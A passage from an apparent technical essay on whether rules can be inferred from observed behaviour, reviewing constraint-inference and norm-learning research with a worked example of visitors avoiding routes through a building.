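A learner that always guesses the largest number of guests it has seen so far will find the limit if there is one. If there isn't, it will keep raising its guess forever. Another learner might conclude at some point that there is no limit, after seeing a finite number of evenings with at most, say, seven guests. But the limit could be seven, and then nothing it sees later will correct the mistake.

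Gold's theorem shows that no strategy for learning rules from compliant behavior always works if the possible rules include an endless series, each more permissive than the one before, plus a rule that permits exactly what at least one rule in the series permits. Every learner then fails on at least one of the possible rules for some order of events, even if it has a better memory or prefers simple rules.

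Gold's setting is in one respect easier than the lobby, because everything permitted eventually appears in the data. If that were true of the four routes, a learner could assume that any route it hasn't yet seen is forbidden, and it would eventually be right. In the research building this strategy gets the courtyard wrong, because the courtyard is permitted but nobody wants to use it. Neither result implies the other, since Gold's problem comes from an infinite number of possible rules and the lobby's comes from permitted options that nobody takes.

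Both problems become easier if somebody tells the learner what is not allowed. Gold also considered an "informant", which presents sentences and labels each one as belonging to the language or not. Learners with an informant can learn far larger collections of languages.

The theorem's practical importance is less clear. Johnson argues that it reveals little about how children learn to speak, because it requires a learner to succeed on every possible sequence of sentences, however strange, and sets no deadline. Hsu and Chater (2010) point to work showing that a learner that uses probabilities and prefers short descriptions of its data can eventually learn what is ungrammatical in a language. Similarly, a long enough record could show that a gallery isn't empty by chance, though it couldn't explain why a courtyard is empty.

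### Inferring what people want

The proof let the observer assume that visitors are good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and ask what behavior then reveals about preferences. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The planner may be any function from rewards to policies. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so further observation could add nothing.

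Under these assumptions, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because we can choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. For example, a visitor who always takes the corridor may like it, dislike it or be indifferent to it.

A common way to choose among explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help. For the visitor in the corridor, the simplest explanations would include these:

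- The visitor wants nothing and takes the corridor regardless.
- The visitor wants to take the corridor and acts on it.
- The visitor wants to avoid the corridor and always does the opposite of what would be best.

A realistic explanation would have to describe the visitor's actual biases, so it would take a longer program. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any explanation also gives another explanation of about the same length. This could have serious consequences for a machine that acts on the person's behalf, because whatever it does, its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss under some reward function that it can't rule out.

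Forbidden sets also fit into this framework, because "take the best option outside F" is a planner. Changing F changes the planner, and the right change in the reward cancels the effect on behavior. The visitors' case shows that this can happen even if the planner makes no mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider inferring preferences hopeless, since people judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. From this agreement, the two researchers infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that a learner can't get them from observation alone. A norm learner needs something similar, such as the assumption that few people mind saving a minute.

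### The premises

The proof depends on five premises. If one of them is false, the learner may have evidence that the visitors' record lacks.

| Premise | In the lobby | What could help if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | All visitors have the same tastes, so they count as one | People with different tastes all avoid the same option |
| No violations | Everyone obeys the rules | Someone breaks a rule, and others react |
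| Fixed options | The same four routes are always open | A route closes, or a new one opens |
| Unknown reward | Nobody has told the observer what visitors like | People pass up something they are known to want |
| No speech | There are no signs, questions or answers | Somebody says what is forbidden |

Most research on learning constraints drops the fourth premise. For example, in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only safe demonstrations, but in their main setting the learner knows the reward and assumes that the demonstrators chose well.

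Demonstrations from people with different preferences can rule out some explanations for what they avoid, but may still not show what is forbidden. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) dropped the assumption that all demonstrations come from one decision-maker. Its 20 demonstrations came from two kinds of simulated traveler, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The program had no labels showing which kind of traveler had made each journey. It correctly inferred that the water squares were off limits, but it also wrongly marked several dry squares that neither kind of traveler had happened to visit.

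### Does it matter, if the behavior is the same?

A robot that signs the book and takes the corridor, as the visitors do, breaks no rule in any of the four worlds. As long as it only copies the visitors, it does not need to know which set of rules is the real one.

Lindner and colleagues' method keeps a learner safe by restricting it to mixtures of safe demonstrations, without requiring it to find out what the demonstrators wanted. They also prove that, with enough good demonstrations, the learner eventually does as well as one that knows the limits, provided that its tasks come from the same mix as the demonstrators'. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only replay what it has seen and may do very badly on a new kind of task. The approach is therefore adequate only as long as future tasks resemble the demonstrated ones, and they might differ in several ways.

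A robot that learns a penalty instead of a ban can break the rule when the reward changes. In the world without rules, the laboratory's reward of −10 consists of −1 for the minute's walk and −9 for the smell. Suppose a delivery is urgent, so the robot loses 20 points per minute instead of one. If it has learned the smell as a penalty, it crosses the laboratory, because the reward there is −20 − 9 = −29, compared with −40 for two minutes in the corridor. A robot that has learned the ban still takes the corridor. With a larger penalty, the first robot would still cross the laboratory if the delivery were urgent enough.

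Chou and colleagues explain that a constraint stored as a penalty is hard to carry over to new tasks, because the learner can no longer tell whether a demonstrator made a detour to avoid the penalty or because the detour suited the task. Kim and colleagues point out that a constraint forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do will also suit new tasks badly, because most of what it forbids was safe.

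When a constraint limits an average, a reward inferred without it can fail even on the original task. Suppose visitors may cross the laboratory on at most one visit in ten and otherwise take the corridor. They like crossing so much that they use the full allowance. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior. Without a constraint, a reward fits this mix of routes only if it makes both equally good. Crossing the laboratory on every visit is then just as good, even though it breaks the limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some environments every reward compatible with the behavior has this defect.

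A robot's options can change. If the corridor fills with smoke, for example, the robot has to know whether it is permitted to go through the gallery or the courtyard instead.

Exemptions can change as well. Suppose the management gives every visitor a pass to the laboratory for one day. If a ban was keeping them out, they will all take the one-minute route, and the chemists will need to put their acid away. If the smell was keeping them out, they will continue to avoid the laboratory. Anyone planning for that day needs to know which it is. The management also needs to know in order to decide whether to lift the ban or get rid of the smell.

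*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compares inverse reinforcement learning with norm inference, which looks for a logical formula that the behavior satisfies. Its main example is a care robot that must give care if, and only if, the person's latest signal was consent. At each step, the robot observes whether it has just given care and whether the person is giving or withdrawing consent at that moment. Each signal arrives with probability 0.1.

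Kasenberg and colleagues used a program that was given the rule to generate 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, then inferred a reward from them with inverse reinforcement learning. They repeated this 500 times. In every trial, the robot that followed the inferred reward did the wrong thing on between 30% and 70% of the steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

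Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to memory, since the right action depends on a signal that may be many steps old. Adding the latest signal to the robot's description of its situation would solve the problem, but they argue that designers can't know in advance which parts of the past a rule will depend on unless they already more or less know the rule.

The memory explanation isn't quite right for this example, because the robot's situation records its last action, and it could obey the rule by repeating that action whenever there is no new signal. The difficulty arises because the program attached rewards only to situations. The next situation depends only on the robot's action and a random signal, so whichever action is best in one situation is best in all of them. The reward can therefore favor always giving care or never giving it, but not switching between the two. A reward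 attached to pairs of situations and actions could have produced the right behavior. Kasenberg and colleagues also did not show norm inference recovering the consent rule. They say that it could in principle, but that the search would take a long time because the formula is complex.

In Kasenberg and colleagues' other experiment, simulated agents moved around a grid of 16 squares, each with a random reward, and there were no norms. Norm inference still produced formulas, and programs that obeyed them often earned nearly as much reward as the original agents. Kasenberg and colleagues count this as a success and compare it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The formulas are good enough for a program that only has to get around the same grid, but a program that reported them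 as the grid's rules would be wrong, because the grid has none.

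## Forbidden or merely disliked

The proof that avoidance can't reveal a ban assumed that the observer didn't know what visitors like. If the observer does know, avoidance can be evidence of a ban. Visitors would avoid a slow, unpleasant courtyard even without a rule, but they would be less likely to all avoid a shortcut. The less likely their avoidance would be without a ban, the more strongly it suggests that there is one.

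### Weighing an avoided route

Suppose that without a ban, each visitor would take a certain route with probability p, regardless of what the others do. The probability that n visitors all avoid it is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the route is forbidden and everyone obeys, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio in favor of a ban is therefore

1/(1 − p)ⁿ.

It doesn't matter which other routes the visitors take, as long as a ban would spread the missing visits over those routes in proportion to their popularity. Each recorded choice is then 1/(1 − p) times as probable under the ban, so n choices together are 1/(1 − p)ⁿ times as probable.

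To find p, the observer needs a model of how people choose. Suppose visitors care only about time, and the probability of each route is proportional to e^(−minutes). Of ten visitors, five take the corridor and five take the gallery.

| Route | Minutes | e^(−minutes) | Probability without a ban | Ratio for a ban after ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1 | 0.368 | 53.4% | 2,100 to 1 |
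| Corridor | 2 | 0.135 | 19.7% | Somebody took it |
| Gallery | 2 | 0.135 | 19.7% | Somebody took it |
| Courtyard | 3 | 0.050 | 7.2% | 2.1 to 1 |

Nobody went through the laboratory or the courtyard, but the evidence against the laboratory is a thousand times stronger. Even the data from the original three visitors would give a ratio of about 10 to 1 for the laboratory.

The ratio still has to be combined with how common bans are. If one route in a hundred is closed to visitors, the odds of a ban start at 1 to 99. Ten visits raise those odds to about 21 to 1 for the laboratory, but only about 1 to 47 for the courtyard.

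These figures depend on how much people care about a minute. If visitors chose at random, each route would have a probability of 1/4, and ten avoidances of any route would favor a ban by about 18 to 1. If each minute mattered three times as much as in the table, the ratio would be over 20 billion to 1 for the laboratory and almost exactly 1 to 1 for the courtyard. So the better people are at getting what they want, the more strongly avoiding a good option suggests a ban, and the less avoiding a bad one does. The figures also assume that the ten visitors decided independently. If nine just followed the first, the record contains closer to one decision than ten.

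### If visitors dislike laboratories

The ratio of 2,100 to 1 assumes that visitors care only about walking time. If they dislike the smell of the laboratory as much as two extra minutes of walking, the probability that a visitor would take the laboratory route without a ban falls from 53% to 13%, and the ratio falls to about 4 to 1.

An observer who knew that the dislike was exactly this strong could make up for it by watching more visitors, but the observer usually doesn't know. Let d be the observer's probability that all visitors dislike laboratories too much to ever enter one. Without a ban, the probability that n visitors all avoid the laboratory is then d + (1 − d)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the ratio is 1 divided by that.

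| Probability of a strong shared dislike | Ratio after ten visits | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,100 | No limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 680 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 |

The ratio can't exceed 1/d, however many visitors come. If d is 1 in 10, ten visits bring the ratio within half a percent of that limit, so the observer can learn almost nothing more about the ban from the eleventh visitor onwards.

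The observer has to get d from outside the record. The assumption that visitors have the same tastes also matters, because dislike is a weaker explanation if the people who avoid the laboratory have little else in common.

### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

Oren and Meneguzzi's procedure uses the same intuition without probabilities. It works on one run at a time, starting with every conceivable obligation as a candidate and no prohibitions.

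1. **Recognize the goal.** The program matches the observed actions against a library of plans, much as a parser works out the structure of a sentence. Signing, walking down the corridor and entering the meeting room match the plan for a visit.
2. **List what happened.** Everything the visitor did or passed through joins *notF*, the set of things that can't be forbidden, and a list of possible duties for this run.
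3. **Generate the other plans** that start in the same place and reach the same goal. Here they lead through the laboratory, the courtyard and the gallery.
4. **Mark the avoided steps** in those plans as possible prohibitions.
5. **Delete** every possible prohibition that anyone has ever been seen to break. Delete every possible obligation for this task that the visitor didn't fulfil, and go on to the next run.

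After the first visit, the possible prohibitions are entering the laboratory, the courtyard and the gallery. Once a visitor walks through the gallery, entering it can no longer be a prohibition, and using the corridor can no longer be an obligation. After all ten visits, the laboratory and the courtyard are still possible prohibitions. Signing the book and entering the meeting room are still possible obligations, although entering the meeting room is just what the visitors came to do.

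The two remaining prohibitions look equally well supported, although their ratios are 2,100 and 2. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that everyone knows the "natural rewards" of the environment, such as which road is full of potholes, but the procedure doesn't use this knowledge. They list options with different costs among its sources of false prohibitions. Other people can also cause false prohibitions, for example if a visitor avoids a route because somebody is blocking it.

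A program can also mistake a place for forbidden because people can't reach it without breaking a rule. In Oren and Meneguzzi's example, one square of a grid can be reached only through two forbidden squares, so the program marks it as forbidden too. They regard this as harmless in practice, since an agent that obeys the rules can't get there anyway, but that holds only while the ban lasts. If a storeroom can be reached only through a forbidden laboratory, and the management later opens the laboratory to visitors, a robot that has learned both prohibitions will still avoid the storeroom.

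False obligations are more numerous, especially in a second version of the procedure that Oren and Meneguzzi describe for groups in which people sometimes break rules. This version counts the evidence for and against each candidate rule, and accepts the rule if the ratio of the two counts exceeds a threshold. If nine visitors avoid the laboratory and one crosses it, the ratio is 9, and the ban can still be accepted despite the violation. But the procedure as printed never increases the count against an obligation, so it would label both the corridor and the gallery obligatory, though no visitor took both. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that the number of possible obligations grows with the data, and suggest that some may be informal conventions.

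There is little evidence that the method works. In an unpublished test on a simulated road network, Oren and Meneguzzi's program identified the prohibited and required places and maneuvers when every driver obeyed the rules. The program used a simpler version of the method that ignored the task a norm belongs to.

One fix is to consider only the alternatives that would have been better for the demonstrator. Chou, Berenson and Ozay did this in their work on the grid of 25 squares. Their program generates paths with a higher reward than the demonstrated one and looks for the constraint along them. In the example of the visitors, this makes the laboratory a candidate but not the courtyard. However, the method doesn't rank the candidates, and a better path may pass through many places, any of which could be the forbidden one.

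### The most probable ban

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a ranking. They assume that the reward is known and that the probability of a whole path is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Under a set of constraints C, a path ξ that breaks none of them has the probability

P(ξ) = e^(R(ξ)) / Z(C),

where R(ξ) is the path's total reward and Z(C) is the sum of e^(R) over all paths that C still allows. The demonstrations fix the top of the fraction, so the only way to make them more probable is to shrink Z(C). The best constraint is the one that removes the most expected behavior without removing anything a demonstrator did. If the removed paths had a total probability of p, each demonstration becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable, which is the ratio for the visitors again.

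Taken literally, this rule always selects the set that forbids everything nobody did. Forbidding the laboratory makes the ten visits about 2,100 times as probable, and forbidding the courtyard as well raises that to about 11,300 times. Scobee and Sastry discuss restricting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints or penalizing large sets, but instead add constraints one at a time. Each round forbids the situation, action or feature that accounts for the most remaining probability. They prove that after two rounds the result covers at least 75% of the probability that the best possible pair would cover, and that the guarantee stays above 63% for any number of rounds.

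The program stops adding constraints when the next one would bring the predicted behavior only slightly closer to the observed behavior. Scobee and Sastry measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and require an improvement of more than 0.1 in their main experiments. For a constraint that no demonstration breaks, the improvement is the natural logarithm of 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability that people would otherwise have chosen the forbidden option. The program therefore forbids an unused option if p is more than about 9.5%.

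On the visitors' record, the first round correctly bans the laboratory. Its expected visits then have to go elsewhere, which raises the courtyard's expected share from 7.2% to 15.5%. That is over the limit, so the second round wrongly bans the courtyard. If the observer also knew that the courtyard was unpleasant, and counted that as one more minute, the share would be 6.3% and the courtyard would stay open, so a small error about what people want is enough to produce the false ban.

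This stopping rule ignores the number of visits, so the program would ban the gallery even if given only the original three visitors, who all took the corridor. Scobee and Sastry's own tests are consistent with this, since the program added fewer false constraints as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the observed behavior closely by adding false constraints.

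The main simulated test used 100 demonstrations on a grid of 81 squares. The program found constraints of all three kinds, and all the ones it found were real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone going from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right would have made that move anyway. A real ban on the courtyard could be missed for the same reason.

In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, which is one of the few ways to find out what people want before a constraint applies. The program located the obstacle, though not every square of it, and added three constraints that didn't exist. Scobee and Sastry deliberately treat physical limits and norms alike. In their example of a car on a particular road, a speed limit of 100 km/h and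 an engine too weak to accelerate faster than 4 m/s² are both constraints. Even a perfect result from their method therefore can't be used to tell whether an action is forbidden or just impossible.

### Learning constraints with neural networks

Checking every situation and action one by one is impractical when a robot's position and speed can take any value. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the list of constraints with a neural network that scores each combination of situation and action from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be allowed.

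Liu and colleagues describe the training as a loop. The program first finds the best behavior it can under the current constraint, which at the start forbids nothing. It then compares this behavior with the demonstrations and lowers the score of anything it did that the demonstrators didn't. It repeats these steps until it behaves like them. A program that began by rushing through the laboratory would find no visitor doing so in the demonstrations, lower the laboratory's score and switch to the corridor and the gallery. If it always chose the fastest available route, it would never try the courtyard and so would never learn to forbid it.

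The loop compares the demonstrators with a program that pursues the same goals but isn't given the rules. The loop can still forbid too much, so the method penalizes low scores, which mark situations as unsafe. Liu and colleagues also note that where the program's path overlaps with the demonstrators', one part of the calculation lowers the score and another raises it. This conflict slows learning and can leave safe situations marked as unsafe.

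The competitor's bad behavior is a practical problem if it has to happen in the real world. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by learning how the robot moves from the safe demonstrations, then calculating nearby paths that would have earned more reward and using them as examples of forbidden behavior. The method also uses a condition from optimization theory. If a small change of path would have increased the reward and the demonstrator didn't make it, some limit must apply at that point. Where the demonstrator hadn't reached a limit, that limit can't have affected the path. In simulated robot tasks, this method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from fixed data, even though those methods also had data from policies that might break the rules.

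### Which constraints can be identified

All these methods find bans on things people would otherwise have done. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made this exact for demonstrators who choose perfectly and whose reward is known. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. A cost, in the sense of a charge for breaking a constraint, explains the demonstrations if it meets three conditions in every situation:

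- An action that the demonstrator sometimes takes carries no more expected cost than the demonstrator's policy as a whole.
- An action that the demonstrator never takes, although it would earn more reward, carries a higher cost.
- An action that the demonstrator never takes, and that would earn no more reward, carries no higher cost.

The second condition follows from the demonstrator's skill. If the laboratory were faster and had no drawbacks, a visitor who took the corridor would have chosen badly. The behavior can't establish the third condition, because a ban on the courtyard would change nobody's route. That condition rests on an extra assumption that excludes bans that don't help explain the behavior. Under ideal conditions, then, a single demonstrator can reveal that the laboratory is forbidden, but not whether the courtyard is.

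The location of a constraint can also be ambiguous. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover the "backward reachable tube", which contains both the actual failures and the situations from which failure is no longer avoidable. Researchers commonly assume that the methods recover only the failures. Suppose a heavy delivery robot needs three meters to stop at full speed. A careful operator will never let it head for the laboratory door at that speed from two meters away, so the learned constraint will forbid full speed in that part of the lobby, even though the rule concerns only the laboratory. A lighter robot could stop in time, so the extra part of the constraint would be wrong for it. The paper concludes that constraints learned on one machine can't simply be transferred to another that moves differently.

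### A ban or a corrected reward

Once the reward is known, a learner can explain an avoided shortcut by adding a ban or by lowering the shortcut's reward. Two recent papers appear to disagree about whether adding the ban is worthwhile.

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proved that constraint inference and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning have the same solution for a broad class of constraints. The usual method of constraint inference has to find a cost function, the weight to give it and the best behavior under both. If multiplying any permitted cost function by a positive number gives another permitted one, the cost function can include the weight. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with a correction added to a known reward.

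Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most of which had to stay out of part of the track. Each method ran five times on each robot. The simple version broke the constraint less often than the established constraint-learning method, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary measures. With some technical improvements, the simple version also collected significantly more reward before the first violation on all four. The results varied a lot from run to run, and the two methods used different training algorithms, so they don't conclude that the simple version is always better.

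Yue and colleagues confirm that corrections are easier to learn. They compare upper bounds on the number of simulated trials each approach needs, and the bound for constraints is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. The bound is 100 times larger for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 times larger for γ = 0.99. The constraint approach uses the additional trials to find out which untaken actions would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's.

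They object that a change in rewards can outweigh a correction, as the urgent delivery outweighed the smell of the laboratory. They prove that a hard constraint, by contrast, keeps the learner away from any action that is both tempting and forbidden in the old environment and the new one. They also give exact conditions under which a correction leads to a violation.

They tested both approaches on four small grids. After learning, they raised the goal's value from 1 point to between 2 and 15 points, and the share of random moves from 5% to 10%. The corrections took fewer rounds to learn, but in these new environments they led to paths through forbidden squares. The learned constraints kept violations close to zero, with about the same reward as the expert's.

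Hugessen and colleagues claim that nothing is lost in transfer, because a learner can use the correction it has found as a constraint in the next task and recalculate its weight. Yue and colleagues' result can also be true, because they carry the correction over as a penalty without recalculating the weight. Liu and colleagues are less sure that Hugessen and colleagues' approach saves effort, since separating the penalty from its weight may be as hard as solving the original problem.

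The more important problem for someone trying to learn norms is that the demonstrations don't show whether an avoided action is forbidden or merely disliked. Yue and colleagues know that their squares are forbidden because they made them so. If visitors avoid the laboratory because it smells, they only dislike going through it. Those in enough of a hurry will go through anyway, and a learner that has inferred a ban will fail to predict this. Wrongly assuming a ban may well be safer than wrongly assuming a dislike, but that isn't evidence that a ban exists.

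### Soft constraints

Few human norms are as absolute as the ban in these examples. Most people would approve if a visitor crossed the laboratory to reach someone who had collapsed. Soft constraints allow for such exceptions by either penalizing violations or limiting how often they happen on average.

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) takes the first approach. It starts from a known reward and looks for the added penalties that best explain what people did. The example grid in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) has penalties of different sizes for particular moves, particular squares and features that several squares share. People then enter a square with a large penalty only for a good reason.

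With prices, the ambiguity between norms and dislikes returns in full. Let w be the price of crossing the laboratory, in minutes. The probability of that route is proportional to e^(−1 − w), whether w stands for the weight of a norm or the strength of a dislike. If w is 3, about 54 out of 1,000 visitors will cross the laboratory and about 400 will take the corridor. An observer who knows the walking times can recover the price from these frequencies:

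w = 1 − ln(54/400) ≈ 3.

More visits make the estimate more precise, but they don't show whether visitors are avoiding something forbidden or something they dislike, because both explanations predict the same frequencies and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. If there is a norm, 54 people broke it, but unless somebody reacts, breaking a soft norm looks the same as putting up with a bad smell.

The size of w can't show whether something is forbidden or merely disliked either. A norm against leaving the gallery door open may have a very small weight, and a fear of enclosed spaces may have a larger weight than most rules. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* deliberately combines the two sides by giving each action in each situation a single value for its "promise", which mixes expected reward with safety. A robot can act on this value,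 but it couldn't use the value alone to tell a visitor whether the laboratory is out of bounds or just unpleasant.

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) takes the second approach, in which the expected total cost of an episode must stay below a threshold. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to tell from behavior whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. Yue and colleagues' safety guarantee no longer applies under this approach, because no single action is ruled out, but they still expect a learned cost to hold up better than a correction when the reward changes.

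An allowance and a fixed penalty lead to different behavior when the stakes change. Suppose visitors cross the laboratory on one visit in ten. A penalty equivalent to about 2.3 minutes would explain this, and so would a rule that permits crossing on 10% of visits. If everyone were in a hurry and each minute counted double, the share of visits through the laboratory would rise to about 25% under the same penalty but stay at 10% under the allowance. Even this comparison wouldn't separate norms from dislikes, because a dislike and a rule enforced by a fixed fine can both act as fixed penalties.

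## Obligatory, permitted or unknown: actions seen always, sometimes or never

An observer can't judge what an avoided route shows without some idea of what visitors want. A learner who lacks this can still learn from whether people always, sometimes or never take each action in a given situation. "Sometimes" is the most useful of the three, because an action that only some law-abiding people take is usually optional. "Always" and "never" each have several possible explanations.

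### Actions that everyone takes

The original three visitors all signed the book, took the corridor and entered the meeting room, but only signing is obligatory. People may also do something every time because there is no other way, because it is the best way, or out of habit.

| Why everyone does it | Example | What would point to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rule requires it | Signing the book | People do it although it costs them something, and others object if somebody doesn't |
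| There is no other way | Coming in by the front door | The floor plan shows no other entrance |
| It is the best way | Taking the fastest open route | People switch when another way becomes better |
| Habit | Hanging a coat on the nearest hook | Newcomers do it differently, and nobody minds |

The time an action takes is the one clue that the visitors' record can already provide. Suppose signing takes half a minute, visitors get nothing out of it, and the probability of each option is again proportional to e^(−minutes). Without a duty, each visitor would sign with a probability of about 38%, and all three would sign with a probability of about 5%. The record therefore favors a duty to sign by about 19 to 1. If the only real alternative to the corridor is the gallery, the record favors a duty to take the corridor by 8 to 1. It gives no evidence for or against a duty to enter the meeting room,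 because the visitors came to the building to go there and would have entered it anyway.

The ratio for the corridor drops to zero as soon as a law-abiding visitor takes the gallery. The ratio for signing grows with every signature, but the chance that all visitors simply like leaving their names limits how far it can grow.

### Actions that some people take

Of the ten later visitors, five took the corridor and five took the gallery. If all of them obeyed the rules, both routes are permitted and neither is obligatory, because some visitors took each route and others did without it. This inference needs no model of what visitors like, but it does need four assumptions:

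- Everyone in the record obeyed the rules. If one visitor sneaks through the laboratory, the learner will conclude that the laboratory is permitted. If one forgets to sign, it will conclude that signing is optional.
- The same rules apply to everyone. If the record includes a chemist who works in the laboratory, the learner may extend the chemist's permission to visitors.
- The learner's description of the situation includes everything the rules depend on. If only first-time visitors have to sign, and the description leaves out whether somebody has been there before, signing will look optional for everyone.
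- The rules stayed the same while the camera was running.

Even then, the conclusion applies to each action separately. Visitors may be free to choose between the corridor and the gallery but still be obliged to take one of them.

### One action or several

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, turn these patterns into an algorithm. They assume that all demonstrators follow the same norms and that every attempted action succeeds. For each situation in a task, the program keeps a set of obligatory actions and a set of permitted ones, both empty at first. It then goes through the demonstrations step by step:

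1. If the action is already in one of the two sets for that situation, nothing changes.
2. If both sets are empty, the action goes into the obligatory set.
3. Otherwise, the program moves any obligatory action to the permitted set and adds the new action there.

Every action in neither set counts as forbidden, unless an instruction or other evidence shows that it isn't. On the visitors' records, the program would reach these conclusions:

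| Action | After the original three visits | After the ten later visits | Real status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the book | Obligatory | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Take the corridor | Obligatory | Permitted | Optional |
| Take the gallery | Forbidden | Permitted | Optional |
| Cross the courtyard | Forbidden | Forbidden | Optional |
| Cross the laboratory | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

It is right about two of the five actions after three visits and four of the five after ten. It remains wrong about the courtyard for as long as visitors dislike the courtyard.

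Scheutz and Little point out that a single set would be enough. The program could list the actions it has seen in each situation and call an action obligatory if it is the only one on the list. The label would be the same whether the learner had seen that action once or a thousand times. Seeing a different action in the same situation would change the label from obligatory to permitted, and no later observation could change it back, so one visitor who forgot to sign would make signing permanently optional.

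After this phase, the program practices its task within the limits it has found. It must take the obligatory action where there is one, and it learns by trial and error which action works best where several are permitted.

### The supermarket

Scheutz and Little tested the algorithm in a simulated supermarket, where the task was to walk to the shopping baskets. The demonstrator was a program that had trained for 2,500 rounds of 100 steps. It lost one point per step and 50 points per norm violation, and gained 1,000 points for reaching the baskets. After training, it produced 1,000 demonstrations.

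The floor has 437 squares, of which 88 are inaccessible or next to the baskets. The norm learner found an obligatory action in 278 of the remaining 349 squares, or 80%. The demonstrator had either never visited the other squares or had moved in more than one way when there.

With these restrictions, a new learner completed the task almost every time from the start of training. An unrestricted learner needed about 1,500 rounds to do well. Scheutz and Little averaged these results over 100 runs.

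Probably none of the 278 obligations is a norm of the supermarket. The simulation monitors twelve norms, such as not running into walls or other shoppers, not leaving through the entrance and not shoplifting. None of them requires a shopper to walk in a particular direction. Shoppers can also stand still, which is normally allowed unless they linger at the exit or leave a cart unattended. A direction would be obligatory only if standing still and every other move broke a norm.

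The 278 obligations therefore almost certainly describe one trained shopper's route. If the baskets are five squares north and five squares west across an open floor, there are 252 equally short ways to reach them. A trained shopper tends to settle on one, and the algorithm then classifies every step of it as obligatory. Another thousand trips by the same shopper would change little, but a second shopper with different habits would turn many of the obligations into permissions.

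This also affects how to interpret the learning speed. In 80% of the squares, the new learner already had the answer from the demonstrations. A program that only copied the demonstrator would have had the same head start, but Scheutz and Little leave that comparison for future work.

Scheutz and Little compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which took about 50 hours on this simple task. It recovered roughly the right reward, with 1,000 points for the baskets and a loss of one point per step. They say that such a reward has no value for learning normative principles. They may be right, but the reward explains the demonstrator's route better than 278 obligations do, since the demonstrator was mostly saving steps.

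The main advantage of only repeating actions seen from law-abiding shoppers is that the learner breaks no norms while it practices, as long as its actions always succeed. An unrestricted learner practicing a complete shopping trip could commit more than 50 violations per round early in training.

### "Must pay"

A second algorithm infers more general obligations by comparing several trips. It finds the places that all of them pass through and checks which facts change between one shared place and the next. If a fact becomes true or false, the algorithm concludes that a shopper must make that change at some point.

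Scheutz and Little applied this to two full shopping trips, one for chicken and one for lettuce. Both shoppers had no basket at one shared square and had one after leaving it. From this, the algorithm inferred that shoppers must at some point have a basket. In the same way, it inferred that they must put something in the basket, pay and go to the exit.

Of the four inferred rules, only the duty to pay resembles one of the monitored norms, the ban on leaving with unpaid food. A shopper who can't find any lettuce and leaves with nothing would break three of the inferred rules but none of the supermarket's. A shopper who took a cart would break the rule about baskets, although the supermarket provides carts.

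Two trips are very little evidence, but more trips wouldn't have helped. The demonstrator followed a plan of getting a basket, fetching the items, paying and leaving, and it had to finish each stage before starting the next. Every trip therefore had to contain all four stages, so the algorithm recovered the plan. Like Oren and Meneguzzi's comparison of plans, the algorithm wrongly treats the purpose of a visit as a duty.

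Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action their program labels obligatory may just be the best one, and that one it labels forbidden may just be a poor one. They also say that obligations tied to particular squares don't transfer easily to a supermarket with a different layout, which is a reason to want general rules such as the duty to pay.

Their other main concern is chance. If a robot slips and lands on a square where it has never seen anyone, the program has no permitted action there and cannot get the robot out. They suggest the robot could try actions until it reaches a familiar square, follow its more general obligations, or consult an AI model with background knowledge of such tasks.

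### Two default rules

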